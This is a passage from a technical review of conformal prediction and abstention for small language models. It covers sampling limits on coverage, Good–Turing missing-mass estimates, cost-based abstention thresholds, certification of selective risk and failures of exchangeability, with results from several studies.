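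The groups can then be treated like the options in a multiple-choice question. Azizi's basic score is the APS score without the group's own share, so Venus scores 0, Mercury 0.5 and Mars 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 keeps Venus and Mercury. Azizi then adjusts the threshold for each question according to how much the answers disagree, but this made almost no difference, as the average set size was about 2.21 groups with both the full adjustment and a simpler version.

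Grouping errors can make the sets too small or too large. If the method puts Venus and Mercury in one group, the user sees only the more frequent name. If it splits one meaning into several groups, the set has extra members, and the right answer may rank too low.

### The sampling limit

A set can miss the right answer in two ways: the model never generated it, or the filter removed it. *MiRD* (2026) bounds the two risks separately. Coverage is the product of the two success rates:

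set coverage = share of questions with a right answer among the samples × share of those on which the filter keeps it

When Azizi repeated the test with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the right answer appeared among the samples for 66.0% of questions. No filter can exceed that coverage, so none can meet a 90% target. A filter that keeps the right answer 90% of the time when it was sampled reaches 59%. The limit for the 8-billion-parameter model was 61.1%, so four times as many parameters raised it by only about five points.

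The main experiment used three smaller models and a 90% target. Each cell gives set coverage and the average number of groups in a set:

| Test | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1%, 1.82 | 81.1%, 2.27 | 67.8%, 1.74 |
| PopQA | 53.3%, 1.74 | 48.7%, 3.57 | 37.3%, 1.94 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7%, 1.77 | 34.0%, 2.31 | 20.7%, 1.66 |

In all nine cases, the filter kept every right answer the model produced, so coverage equalled the sampling limit.

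The set sizes are more worrying than the coverage. Gemma's SimpleQA sets held fewer than two answers on average, yet four out of five did not include the right one. Users can tell from a large set that the answer is uncertain. An inaccurate model produces large sets on a multiple-choice test, but in free text its sets can be small because it keeps giving the same few wrong answers.

An earlier comparison found the same ceiling on coverage. *COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a frequency-based method on TriviaQA with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and coverage stayed between 64% and 65% for every target from 68% to 75%. The paper's own method came close to its targets, including one of 90%, but it adds the reference answer to the candidates whenever the model hasn't produced it. A deployed system can't do that because it has no reference answer.

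### Setting a target that the model can reach

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest miss rate that sampling allows and guarantees coverage only for target miss rates above it. To allow for the new question, its threshold rule adds one to the number of labelled questions with no right answer among the samples. If 68 of 200 labelled questions have none, the lowest miss rate the rule can certify is (68 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 34%.

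Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, also calibrate how many samples to draw:

1. Choose a limit α on how often the samples may contain no right answer.
2. For each number of samples up to a maximum, count the labelled questions without a right answer and compute an upper limit on the true rate with 95% confidence.
3. Use the smallest number of samples whose upper limit is at most α. If even the maximum is not enough, refuse the target.
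4. Choose a limit β on how often the filter may remove every right answer. Set the filter's threshold using only the labelled questions that have a right answer among their samples.

With 200 labelled questions and α = 10%, step 3 accepts a number of samples only if at most 12 questions lack a right answer. If both limits hold, at least (1 − α)(1 − β) of the sets contain a right answer, so the total miss rate is at most:

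1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

On TriviaQA with α = 5% and β = 10%, the bound on the miss rate is 14.5%. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had average miss rates between 12.5% and 13.8%. Filtering reduced the average set for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 7.9 answers to 5.5. The filter checks each answer's probability but not whether it repeats another answer, so some of the 5.5 may be rewordings. On CoQA, where the model reads a passage first, the main results use α = 25%, so the bound is 28.75% even with β = 5%.

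SAFER's refusal step matters. An earlier method, which assumed that every question had a right answer among the sampled answers, missed more than 6% of TriviaQA questions with one model when the limit was 3%. But SAFER may slightly overstate its final guarantee. It claims that the combined bound holds with 95% confidence for the user's own batch of labelled questions, but the technique behind step 4 controls the miss rate only on average over batches.

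### Adding an element for unseen answers

Noorani and colleagues keep the high target and add an element called "Everything Else" to some of the sets. It stands for every answer the model has not generated, so a set that includes it counts as covering the right answer even when none of the listed answers is right. They try to use it as rarely as possible.

Their method estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that a new sample would have a meaning not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate is:

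missing mass ≈ number of meanings seen exactly once / number of samples

In the planet example, Mars is the only answer that appears exactly once in the ten samples, so the estimated missing mass is 10%. If all ten answers had been different, it would be 100%. A sampled answer's nonconformity score is one minus its estimated probability, and the score of "Everything Else" is two minus the missing mass. "Everything Else" therefore enters the set only when the threshold is high. As the threshold rises, it enters first for the questions with the most varied answers.

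A related estimate determines when to stop sampling. One more sample lowers the missing mass by about 2 × D / t², where D is the number of meanings seen exactly twice and t is the number of samples so far. If two meanings have each appeared twice in ten samples, the expected reduction is four percentage points. The method stops sampling when the expected reduction is too small, which saves samples for questions where they help more.

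Noorani and colleagues compared this with conformal language modeling, which they extended with the same element, using the same average number of samples:

| Test and model | Target | Sets with "Everything Else", conformal language modeling | Missing-mass method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, Llama 3 8B | 60% | 40% | 7% |
| Dates, Llama 3 8B | 70% | 32% | 25% |
| GSM8K, Mixtral 8x7B | 95% | 70% | 16% |

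The best-known result, on GSM8K, comes from a model too large to run on most laptops. For the smaller Llama 3, the gain was large on questions about shapes, but on questions about dates it was no larger than the variation between random splits of the data.

The missing mass, like agreement among repeated samples, can't reveal mistakes that the model makes consistently. If all ten answers are "Mercury", the estimate is zero even if "Mercury" is wrong. The coverage guarantee still holds because the threshold comes from labelled questions, but the method then adds the element to the wrong sets.

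Azizi measured how well several signals detect that the right answer is missing, across 29 combinations of model and test with 50 samples per question. Each signal decided when to add an abstention label, which counts as correct if no sampled answer is right:

| Signal | AUROC | Sets with the label | Label correct | Coverage, counting the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.780 | 45.9% | 56.9% | 92.4% |
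| Disagreement between answers | 0.696 | 50.6% | 48.1% | 91.8% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.550 | 87.8% | 37.1% | 98.9% |

The Good–Turing estimate was barely better than chance. Even the trained detector added its label to nearly half of the sets, and the label was wrong 43% of the time. The coverage of 92.4% is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of sets that carry the label.

### Predicting which questions the model can answer

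Azizi also tried using a simple classifier to predict from the question alone, before sampling, whether any of the samples would contain a right answer. The system then computes its threshold from the labelled questions that the classifier marks as answerable. If a share ρ of those questions has no right answer among the samples, coverage in that group lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. With α = 10% and ρ = 25%, coverage is between 65% and 75%.

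Average coverage was 65% overall and 74% in the group marked as answerable, still well short of the 90% target. The improvement came from selecting easier questions, not from finding more right answers. The classifier's AUROC averaged 0.67, even after Azizi excluded the runs where it was close to chance.

Classifiers trained on one model's results predicted another model's results almost as well, with an average AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.80 on the original. This suggests the models fail on many of the same questions. But the test used the same questions for training and scoring, so it doesn't show how well such a classifier would work on new ones. If it did work on new questions, a phone could skip 50 attempts at a question its model can't answer.

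### Token probabilities or repeated sampling?

When answers are free text, frequencies have an advantage over the probability of a single text, because different wordings of the same answer can be grouped and counted together. The probability of a single text is only part of the probability of its meaning, and it usually falls as the text gets longer.

*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviewed 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models. Methods without access to token probabilities tended to come closer to their coverage targets and give smaller sets than methods with access, especially in free text, although the reviewers had expected them to do worse.

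That is weak evidence about small models. The review compares results from papers that used different models, data splits and sampling settings, and the reviewers warn about these differences. Their subgroup comparisons don't separate models by size, and many of the methods that don't use token probabilities were tested on GPT-3.5, which is not a small model.

Direct tests on small models give mixed results. In multiple choice, Testoni and Calixto found that repeated sampling worked best, but Ke and colleagues found that option probabilities usually worked better. In free text, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that conformal language modeling, which used probabilities, reached 76% coverage with Llama 2 7B, while the frequency-based method stayed near 64%. The model could evidently produce more correct answers than the frequency-based method found. But the two methods also sample differently,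 so using probabilities instead of frequencies may not explain the gap.

When the answer is free text, both kinds of score require repeated sampling to find candidate answers, so counting the samples adds little computation beyond grouping them. The evidence doesn't yet show which score gives a small model better prediction sets.

### When the judge of correctness is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on an automatic judge that decides whether an answer is right. The same judge labels the calibration questions and usually scores the test, so measured coverage can be perfect even if the judge is often wrong.

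Quach and colleagues required an exact match on TriviaQA, ignoring articles, capitalization and punctuation. For news summaries, they used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and accepted scores of at least 0.35. On the planet question, that rule would accept a wrong answer and reject the right one. Compared with the reference "The hottest planet is Venus", the answer "The hottest planet is Mercury" shares four words out of five and scores 0.8, while "Venus" scores 0.33.

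A judge that rejects correct answers makes the sampling limit look lower than it is and can enlarge the sets. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous, and the risk grows with the number of samples. If a judge independently accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 2%, it will accept at least one of 20 wrong answers 33% of the time. A model with a true sampling limit of 66% would then appear to have one of 77%.

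Wang, Fan and Wang report that even the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 met the 5% sampling limit on TriviaQA. This is surprising because Azizi found right answers for only 81% of TriviaQA questions with the larger Qwen3 8B. Lenient judging may explain part of the difference, since SAFER's default judge accepts any answer whose sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6. The studies also used different questions and sampling temperatures, which may have contributed.

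Azizi used several text comparisons to judge answers, then had a language model recheck the answers they rejected, but not all of those they accepted. Such a check can recover correct answers that the first judge missed, but it leaves many wrong answers accepted. Anyone who calibrates a small model on free text should therefore have a person check a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers. If 90% of prediction sets contain a correct answer according to the judge, but one in ten of those sets actually contains none, the true coverage is only 81%.

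## When should a small model abstain, and what does abstaining cost?

A small model should abstain when the expected harm from a wrong answer is greater than the harm from leaving the question unanswered. If an error is five times as harmful as an abstention, Qwen2.5-7B should answer only about a fifth of the English medical questions in Mariya's study. A prediction set only lists possible answers, so its size doesn't determine whether the model should abstain, and the system needs a separate rule for acting on the set.

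### Four ways to use the same output

In the question about planets, a cutoff of 20% produced a set with Mercury (47%) and Venus (38%). A system could respond in four ways:

- Answer only one-option sets. This set has two options, so the system abstains.
- Answer above a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 80% the system abstains, and with a threshold of 40% it answers Mercury and is wrong.
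- Show the whole set. The user sees Mercury and Venus and has to choose.
- Pass the question on. A person or another model answers it, usually at a higher cost.

A large set forces the system to abstain only under the one-option rule, and even that rule doesn't require high confidence. With a 40% cutoff, the set would contain only Mercury, and the system would give that wrong answer with 47% confidence.

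The target coverage works as an indirect confidence threshold for the one-option rule. Mariya found that Qwen without temperature scaling gave one-option sets for 20.3% of the English questions at a 95% target, 30.3% at 90% and 48.2% at 80%.

A system can avoid some abstentions by showing the whole prediction set. With temperature scaling and a 90% target, 52% of Qwen's English sets held two or three options, so showing them could let the system rule out at least one option on 75% of the questions. Mariya's figures imply that these two- and three-option sets contained the correct answer about 88% of the time, slightly below the target.

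### The cost of an error and the cost of abstaining

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, c the cost of an error and a the cost of abstaining. A right answer costs nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and abstaining costs a. Answering is cheaper if (1 − p) × c < a, which rearranges to:

p > 1 − a/c

If an error is five times as bad as an abstention, the system should answer only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 0.8. If an error is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.5. If abstaining is as bad as an error, the system should always answer.

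The same rule covers passing a question on. Suppose a person or a stronger model would be right with probability q and charges m for the work. Passing the question on has an expected cost of m + (1 − q) × c, so the small model should answer if:

p > q − m/c

If the helper is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9) and the penalty for consulting the helper is one tenth of the penalty for an error, the confidence threshold for abstaining is 0.8. If the helper is right only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.5.

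These thresholds are probabilities, so they work only if the confidence scores are calibrated. Models B and C each get 60 of 100 questions right and rank their answers identically. B's two confidence values, 0.9 and 0.3, are calibrated, but C's, 0.99 and 0.8, are too high. If an abstention costs a and an error costs 4a, the threshold is 0.75. Model B answers 50 questions with 5 errors and abstains on the rest, for a total cost of 70a. Model C answers all 100 with 40 errors, which costs 160a, while abstaining on every question would have cost 100a.

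### Learning the threshold from labelled data

Someone using Model C could instead try several thresholds on labelled questions. Any threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 would reduce the cost to 70a, the same as for Model B, because only the ranking of the answers matters for this method. Shen proves this for every correction that replaces a confidence c with g(c), where g is strictly increasing:

1. Suppose the system accepts every answer with a confidence of at least t. Since g keeps the order, c ≥ t exactly when g(c) ≥ g(t). A threshold of g(t) on the corrected scale therefore accepts the same answers.
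2. Now suppose the system accepts some answers using a threshold on the corrected scale. Setting the original threshold to the lowest original confidence among them accepts the same answers again.
3. The answer rate and the error rate among accepted answers depend only on which answers the system accepts. Both scales therefore offer the same combinations of the two.

Platt scaling can't let a system answer more questions at the same error rate, but it can make the threshold easier to interpret. In one of Shen's examples, Qwen2.5 14B used a threshold of 70.2% on TruthfulQA after Platt scaling. One answer had a stated confidence of 100% and a corrected confidence of 94%, so the system gave it. Another answer, to a legal question about domestic violence, had a stated confidence of 90% and a corrected confidence of 69.6%, so the system deferred to a person. The second answer was wrong. A threshold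 of 95% on the original scale would have led to the same two decisions.

The proof doesn't cover isotonic regression, which can merge confidence values, or temperature scaling of option probabilities, which can change how questions rank.

### Risk–coverage curves on medical questions

A risk–coverage curve shows every combination of answer rate and error rate that a confidence ranking offers. "Coverage" here means the share of questions the system answers, and "risk" means selective risk, the error rate among those answers. The curve comes from sorting the answers by confidence and calculating the selective risk for the most confident 10%, 20% and so on.

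Mariya ranked answers by the gap between the log-scores of the top two options. Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number, so it leaves these results exactly as they were. This is the selective risk at five answer rates:

| Model and language | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 43.9% | 38.6% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 57.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% | 44.3% | 35.4% |
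| Jais, English | 63.1% | 61.5% | 59.0% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| Jais, Arabic | 69.2% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 54.3% |

Abstaining helped Qwen much more than Jais because Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better. Its AUROC in English was 0.734, compared with 0.600 for Jais. Ranking by the top option's probability helped Jais slightly, lowering its English risk at a 20% answer rate from 44.8% to 43.0%.

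The cost rule shows what these curves are worth. Here is the total cost per 1,000 English questions, in units of one abstention:

| Model and cost of an error | Answer all | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | Answer none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, error costs 5 | 2,195 | 1,744 | 1,324 | 1,034 | 898 | 1,000 |
| Qwen, error costs 2 | 878 | 818 | 770 | 774 | 839 | 1,000 |
| Jais, error costs 5 | 3,155 | 2,660 | 2,170 | 1,702 | 1,248 | 1,000 |
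| Jais, error costs 2 | 1,262 | 1,184 | 1,108 | 1,041 | 979 | 1,000 |

If an error is as bad as five abstentions, using Qwen only for the fifth of the questions it is most confident about gives a total penalty about 10% lower than not using it at all. With the same weighting, Jais gives a higher penalty than no model at every answer rate in the table. If an error is only as bad as two abstentions, Qwen should answer about half of the questions, and Jais is barely worth using.

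The average error rate can be a misleading guide to how many questions a model should answer. Raising Qwen's answer rate from 20% to 40% adds 200 answers per 1,000 questions, and about 67 of these (34%) are wrong. Yet the selective risk across all answers at the 40% rate is 21.7%, close to the 20% error limit implied by a threshold of 0.8. The added answers are worth giving if an error is twice as bad as an abstention, but not if it is five times as bad.

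Temperature scaling made Qwen's one-option sets rarer (23.4% of English questions instead of 30.3%) but more accurate, and hardly changed how useful the one-option rule was. The total penalty per 1,000 questions, measured in abstentions, fell from 942 to 922 if an error counts as much as five abstentions, but rose from 795 to 828 if it counts as much as two. The one-option sets contained about 49 wrong answers per 1,000 questions before scaling and 31 after. The risk–coverage curve gives roughly 54 and 31 at the same answer rates, so scaling mostly moved the system to a different point on nearly the same curve.

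### Three guarantees that sound alike

A promise of "at most 10% errors" can mean three different things:

- Set coverage: P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 90%
- Overall error bound: P(the system answers and is wrong) ≤ 10%
- Selective risk bound: P(the system is wrong, given that it answers) ≤ 10%

The two error bounds are related by a simple product:

overall error = answer rate × selective risk

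If a system answers 200 of 1,000 questions and 100 of those answers are wrong, its error rate is 10% over all questions but 50% over the questions it answered. A selective risk bound of 10% applies only to the answered questions, so it would allow at most 20 wrong answers.

Conformal sets also limit the overall error of the one-option rule. An answer under that rule is wrong only when the set missed the correct answer, so 90% coverage keeps the overall error at or below 10%. But if only 23.4% of the sets have one option, up to 43% of those could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Qwen's measured rate was 13.3%, which reflects how well it ranked its answers and which conformal prediction does not guarantee.

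Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, is more useful than overall error because a user can see whether the system answered. They contrast their method with earlier work by Yadkori and colleagues, which bounds the overall error. That bound may be enough for an operator who wants to limit the total number of errors across all users.

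Selective risk, the error rate among the questions a model answers, is harder to control than overall error. Raising the confidence threshold never adds wrong answers, so it cannot increase overall error, but it can increase selective risk by removing a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Balaji (2026) notes in *Certified by Abstention* that conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of error, therefore does not apply directly to selective risk.

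### How to certify a threshold

If a system makes no errors on ten labelled questions above its threshold, its true selective risk could still be 20%. A Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this kind of luck:

1. Choose a threshold and count the labelled questions above it, n, and the errors among them, k.
2. Find the highest true error rate at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ. This is the upper limit on the selective risk, with a confidence of 1 − δ.
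3. Certify the threshold if the upper limit is no higher than the risk the user will tolerate.

With a true risk of r, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Certifying a risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence from a sample with no errors therefore requires 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or at least 29 answers.

Trying several thresholds and keeping the best gives luck more chances. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. Balaji's formula for the smallest error-free sample, with G thresholds, is:

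n = ⌈ln(G/δ) / −ln(1 − r)⌉

At 95% confidence it gives:

| Tolerated risk | One threshold | 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 answers | 27 answers |
| 10% | 29 answers | 57 answers |
| 5% | 59 answers | 117 answers |

These counts include only the questions the system answers. If it answers a fifth of the labelled questions, getting 57 answers takes about 285 questions, and one error among the 57 prevents certification. If it answers all of 200 labelled questions, it can make up to 12 errors and still be certified at 10% risk with one threshold, or up to 8 with 20 thresholds.

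### What Shen could certify

Shen applied this procedure to all 22 combinations of model and test, using the 200 labelled questions from each test and a confidence of 95%. At a tolerated risk of 20%, it certified a threshold for three of them:

| Model and test | Error without abstaining | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
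| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The two models certified on ARC-Challenge were already well below the 20% error limit without abstaining. Abstaining brought a model's error from above the limit to below it only on TruthfulQA, where the system left more than half of the questions unanswered.

At a tolerated risk of 10%, Shen's procedure certified nothing, although the 14-billion-parameter model had a test error of only 8.1% on ARC-Challenge. The sample of 200 questions was too small. At that error rate, the model would get about 16 of them wrong on average, twice as many as the bound allows with 20 thresholds. Such a model would need about 2,000 labelled questions to have an even chance of passing.

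Luck probably affected the results at 20% too. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got no certificate on ARC-Challenge, although its test accuracy of 89.2% was higher than that of the certified 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. With 20 thresholds, a model that answers all 200 questions can make about 24 errors and still be certified. At its test error rate, Gemma would make about 22 on average, so ordinary bad luck in the batch would have been enough to fail it.

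Shen used the same 200 labelled questions to fit Platt scaling and to choose the threshold. Such reuse would normally invalidate a guarantee, but it doesn't here because the raw confidence values determine the possible groups of accepted answers without the labels, and a strictly increasing correction leaves these groups unchanged. This argument doesn't apply to isotonic regression, where the labels help determine the groups.

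### Higher answer rates from repeated samples

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, got much higher answer rates with the same kind of bound. They sampled ten answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the entropy of the groups as the uncertainty score. The score doesn't need to be calibrated, because the method uses only its ranking. These are average answer rates on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, over 100 random splits of the data:

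| Model | Error without abstaining | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.9% | 17.6% | 62.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 57.2% | 76.6% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 60.8% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 86.5% | 100% |

Even the 3-billion-parameter model could answer most questions at 10% risk. At 5%, it had no valid threshold in 34 of the 100 splits. The older Vicuna 7B, with an error rate of 41%, had no valid threshold in 66 splits at 10% risk and in all 100 at 5%.

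Better ranking from repeated samples probably explains part of the difference from Shen's results, though the tests were different and Dong and Shinnou used half of each dataset for calibration. They also made the test easier to pass by using the full δ for each threshold in their experiments, although their proof divides δ by the number of thresholds. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. But the published algorithm checks every threshold, even after a failure, and keeps the last one that passes, so the proof doesn't cover it.

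The measured risk still averaged below the target in nearly every case, which suggests the method works reasonably well in practice. A user who needs a formal guarantee should apply the correction or stop at the first failure.

### When certificates are rare

A valid procedure can still issue certificates that are mostly wrong. Suppose it has a 10% chance at most of certifying a threshold that is too risky. This limit counts all the batches of labelled questions that a user could have drawn, including those that yield no certificate. If only 5% of batches yield one, every certificate could be wrong and the procedure would still meet its guarantee. Balaji gives the general limit:

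P(the certificate is wrong, given that the procedure issued it) ≤ δ / P(the procedure issues a certificate)

In Balaji's simulations, the standard procedure certified an overly risky threshold in at most 0.3% of batches. But in one setting it issued a certificate in only 0.4% of batches, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The errors were usually mild, with the true risk typically 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms. For a 10% target, that means a true risk of about 10.4% to 11.2%.

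Balaji also tested seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using 67 to 158 labelled problems per model. The target for selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, was three quarters of the model's ordinary error rate. Across 21 combinations of model and confidence signal, the standard procedure issued a certificate in 10% of batches on average and accepted 5% of the answers.

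An improved version makes better use of the same labels:

1. Use separate training data to fix the list of thresholds in advance.
2. Start at a threshold with enough labelled answers above it for a certificate to be possible.
3. Test it with the full δ. If it passes, move to the next lower threshold.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

This avoids dividing δ, because the procedure can certify a threshold that is too risky only if it certifies the first such threshold in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The improved version issued certificates in 28% of batches and accepted 16% of the answers.

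Better ranking of answers would help more than a better bound. In a simulated model with a 16% error rate and a 12% target, an AUROC of 0.76 was enough to get a certificate in most batches with about 200 labelled problems, and to accept half of the answers with about 500. With an AUROC of 0.66, the system accepted fewer than half even with 3,000 problems. None of the stated confidences in Shen's study reached an AUROC of 0.66. In Balaji's real data, when the target was the model's ordinary error rate, a simple classifier on the model's hidden layers accepted two to three times as many answers as the interpretable signals did.

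### Conformal methods built for abstention

Xu and colleagues adapt conformal prediction to fix the answer rate in advance. They rank the labelled questions by uncertainty score and take the threshold from that ranking, as split conformal prediction does with nonconformity scores. If the user wants the system to answer half of all questions, it will on average answer between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/(n + 1) of them, where n is the number of labelled questions.

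They then use Bayes' rule to estimate how many of those answers are right:

P(right, given answered) = P(answered, given right) × P(right) / P(answered)

If the model's accuracy is 50%, and the system answers half of the questions and keeps 80% of the right answers, then 80% of the answers it gives are right.

The guarantee for this second quantity has a gap because its proof assumes that the accuracy measured on the labelled questions is the true accuracy. With 200 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy is 54% or higher in about one batch in seven. At 54%, the formula would give a guarantee of 86% instead of 80%.

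The uncertainty score may be the more useful contribution. It measures how strongly the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation of the text, and a trained correction combines this with token probabilities. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, its AUROC was 0.86 on TruthfulQA, where the best alternative reached 0.70, and 0.71 on GSM8K, where the best alternative reached 0.56. On CommonsenseQA, it improved only from 0.71 to 0.72. Across six tests, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were right. Unlike Platt scaling, the correction can change the ranking of answers by confidence, but it needs a lot of labelled data. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to train it, while the alternatives had no such training.

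*Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can give a single answer, give a set of answers or abstain. The system compares one minus the top option's probability with two thresholds. It gives one answer if the value is below the lower threshold, a set if it is between the two, and abstains if it is above the upper one. Both thresholds are learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards accuracy and penalizes abstentions and large sets.

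Compared with LAC, a measure of how accuracy improves as the system rejects uncertain answers rose from 0.692 to 0.893 for Qwen 7B and from 0.828 to 0.916 for Qwen 14B. These results are probably too optimistic, because the training procedure scores each pair of thresholds on the test questions. The reported coverage of about 92% for both models counts an abstention as a success when it avoids a wrong answer, so a system that always abstained would score very well.

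### Passing hard questions to a reasoning model

A system can also use set size to choose which model answers. *CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a LAC set from an ordinary model's option probabilities. If the set is small, that model answers. Otherwise the question goes to a reasoning model, which writes many more tokens before answering. In the main tests, both models had about 8 or 14 billion parameters, so a laptop with enough memory could run the pair without a network connection.

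| Ordinary model and test | Ordinary | Reasoning | Router | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, elementary mathematics | 41.6% | 79.9% | 78.2% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, elementary mathematics | 46.9% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, college mathematics | 36.2% | 83.8% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Chinese chemistry | 82.1% | 71.6% | 82.9% | 68.0% |

Compared with sending every question to the reasoning model, token savings were small on mathematics, where the ordinary models were weak, and large on Chinese chemistry, where the ordinary model outperformed the reasoning model. Sending every chemistry question to the reasoning model would have lowered accuracy by ten points.

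Su and colleagues also adapted the method to GSM8K, which has no answer options, by having the ordinary model list its four most likely answers and adding "Others" as a fifth option. The router kept 32.9% of the questions on the ordinary model and got 77.9% right, 1.1 points below the reasoning model alone.

Conformal sets did little better here than an ordinary confidence threshold. On elementary mathematics with Qwen, handing off every question with a top probability below 70% gave 92.1% accuracy and saved 20.8% of the tokens, compared with 92.4% and 22.8% for the conformal router.

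The router's main convenience is that it picks α automatically. It searches for a value that gives varied set sizes and a balanced split between one-option sets and larger ones. Su and colleagues chose α using the sets for the test questions. This doesn't require the correct answers, but a deployed system would need a batch of questions before it could choose α. The usual coverage guarantee also assumes that α is fixed in advance.

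### Giving the model an option to abstain

A simpler approach is to add "I don't know" to the answer options. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* on two medical question datasets. They made four versions of each question, with and without an option to abstain, and with and without the facts needed to answer it. They built LAC and APS prediction sets with a 90% coverage target.

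Larger prediction sets were generally associated with lower accuracy and more frequent abstention. Adding an option to abstain enlarged the sets much more than removing key facts did. Machcha and colleagues interpret this increase as greater uncertainty, but the sets may have grown partly because the extra option gives each one another possible member.

Asking models to reason step by step or showing them worked examples had little effect on how often they abstained. Qwen models abstained slightly less often with thinking mode on.

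The models also abstained far too rarely. Human annotators reviewed questions with key facts removed and judged abstention appropriate in 77.55% of cases. The model abstained in only 13.16% of those cases. When it abstained, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention, and 7 abstentions, 5 of them appropriate. Abstaining on seven questions at random would have been appropriate five or six times on average, so this small sample gives no evidence that the model was more likely to abstain when it should have.

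Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* that state-of-the-art models seldom abstained even when the question was hidden. Until models get better at abstaining, a threshold on a confidence score is a safer way to decide than letting the model choose when to say "I don't know".

### Is a model that mostly abstains any use?

Heavy abstention discards many right answers. When Qwen answers only its most confident 20% of the English medical questions, it avoids about 419 errors per 1,000 questions but also withholds about 381 right answers. People must then handle the other 800 questions, so it is reasonable to question whether the model is worth running.

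Shen argues that refusal is the right default when the stakes are high. A procedure that always returns a threshold could allow a model to act alone when it shouldn't. Sometimes returning no threshold shows that the model lacks the needed capability and leaves the decision to a person.

That argument is strong when a competent person is available and errors do much more harm than delays. It is weaker for a farmer with a diseased crop and no network, for whom getting no answer may be almost as harmful as getting a wrong one. The cost rule then favours answering at low confidence, or showing a set of two or three options.

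A missing certificate doesn't prove that a model is unsafe. Shen's procedure rejected a model even though its 8.1% error rate was below the 10% limit, because 200 questions were too few to prove that it qualified. If a model's measured error is below the limit, collecting more labels may be better than abandoning the model.

For the weakest models, the objection to heavy abstention is mostly right. If one error is as bad as five abstentions, Jais isn't worth using on the English questions at any answer rate in Mariya's results. Certifying a threshold wouldn't change that. A user would need a more accurate model, or a confidence score that is better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

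## When does the guarantee fail after deployment?

The coverage guarantee fails when correct answers are scored differently on the questions in use than on the labelled questions. New subjects can cause this, and so can a change of temperature or quantization, even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. After a change of settings, rerunning the labelled questions restores the guarantee, but a change of subject or users usually requires new labels.

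### What breaks exchangeability

The proof of coverage needs the labelled and new questions to be exchangeable. Four common events break this:

- New subjects or users arrive. A clinic that set its threshold on general medical questions might start asking mostly about surgery.
- Someone edits the prompt. In the tests by Mariya, even the ending of the prompt affected how much probability the answer letters received, so a threshold from one ending may not suit another. The study didn't measure coverage after such a change.
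- The model build or its settings change, for example when an update replaces an 8-bit version with a 4-bit one.
- Someone decides which questions to count after seeing the sets.

The last problem can arise even if nothing about the system changes. With temperature scaling, 39.6% of Qwen's sets for the Arabic medical questions contained every option, and therefore the correct answer. An interface might hide these sets because they are useless, but the remaining sets would then contain the correct answer only about 84% of the time, compared with 90.1% for all sets.

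Selecting among the labelled questions can also make the guarantee fail. Vellore and Jha warn against filtering them by whether the model answered correctly. In the nine-question example with an 80% target, the cutoff was a probability of 0.05. Suppose someone discards the two questions whose correct answers had probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, because the model didn't know them. With seven questions left, the cutoff rises to 0.30. This corresponds to the seventh smallest of the original nine scores, so the real coverage is 70%.

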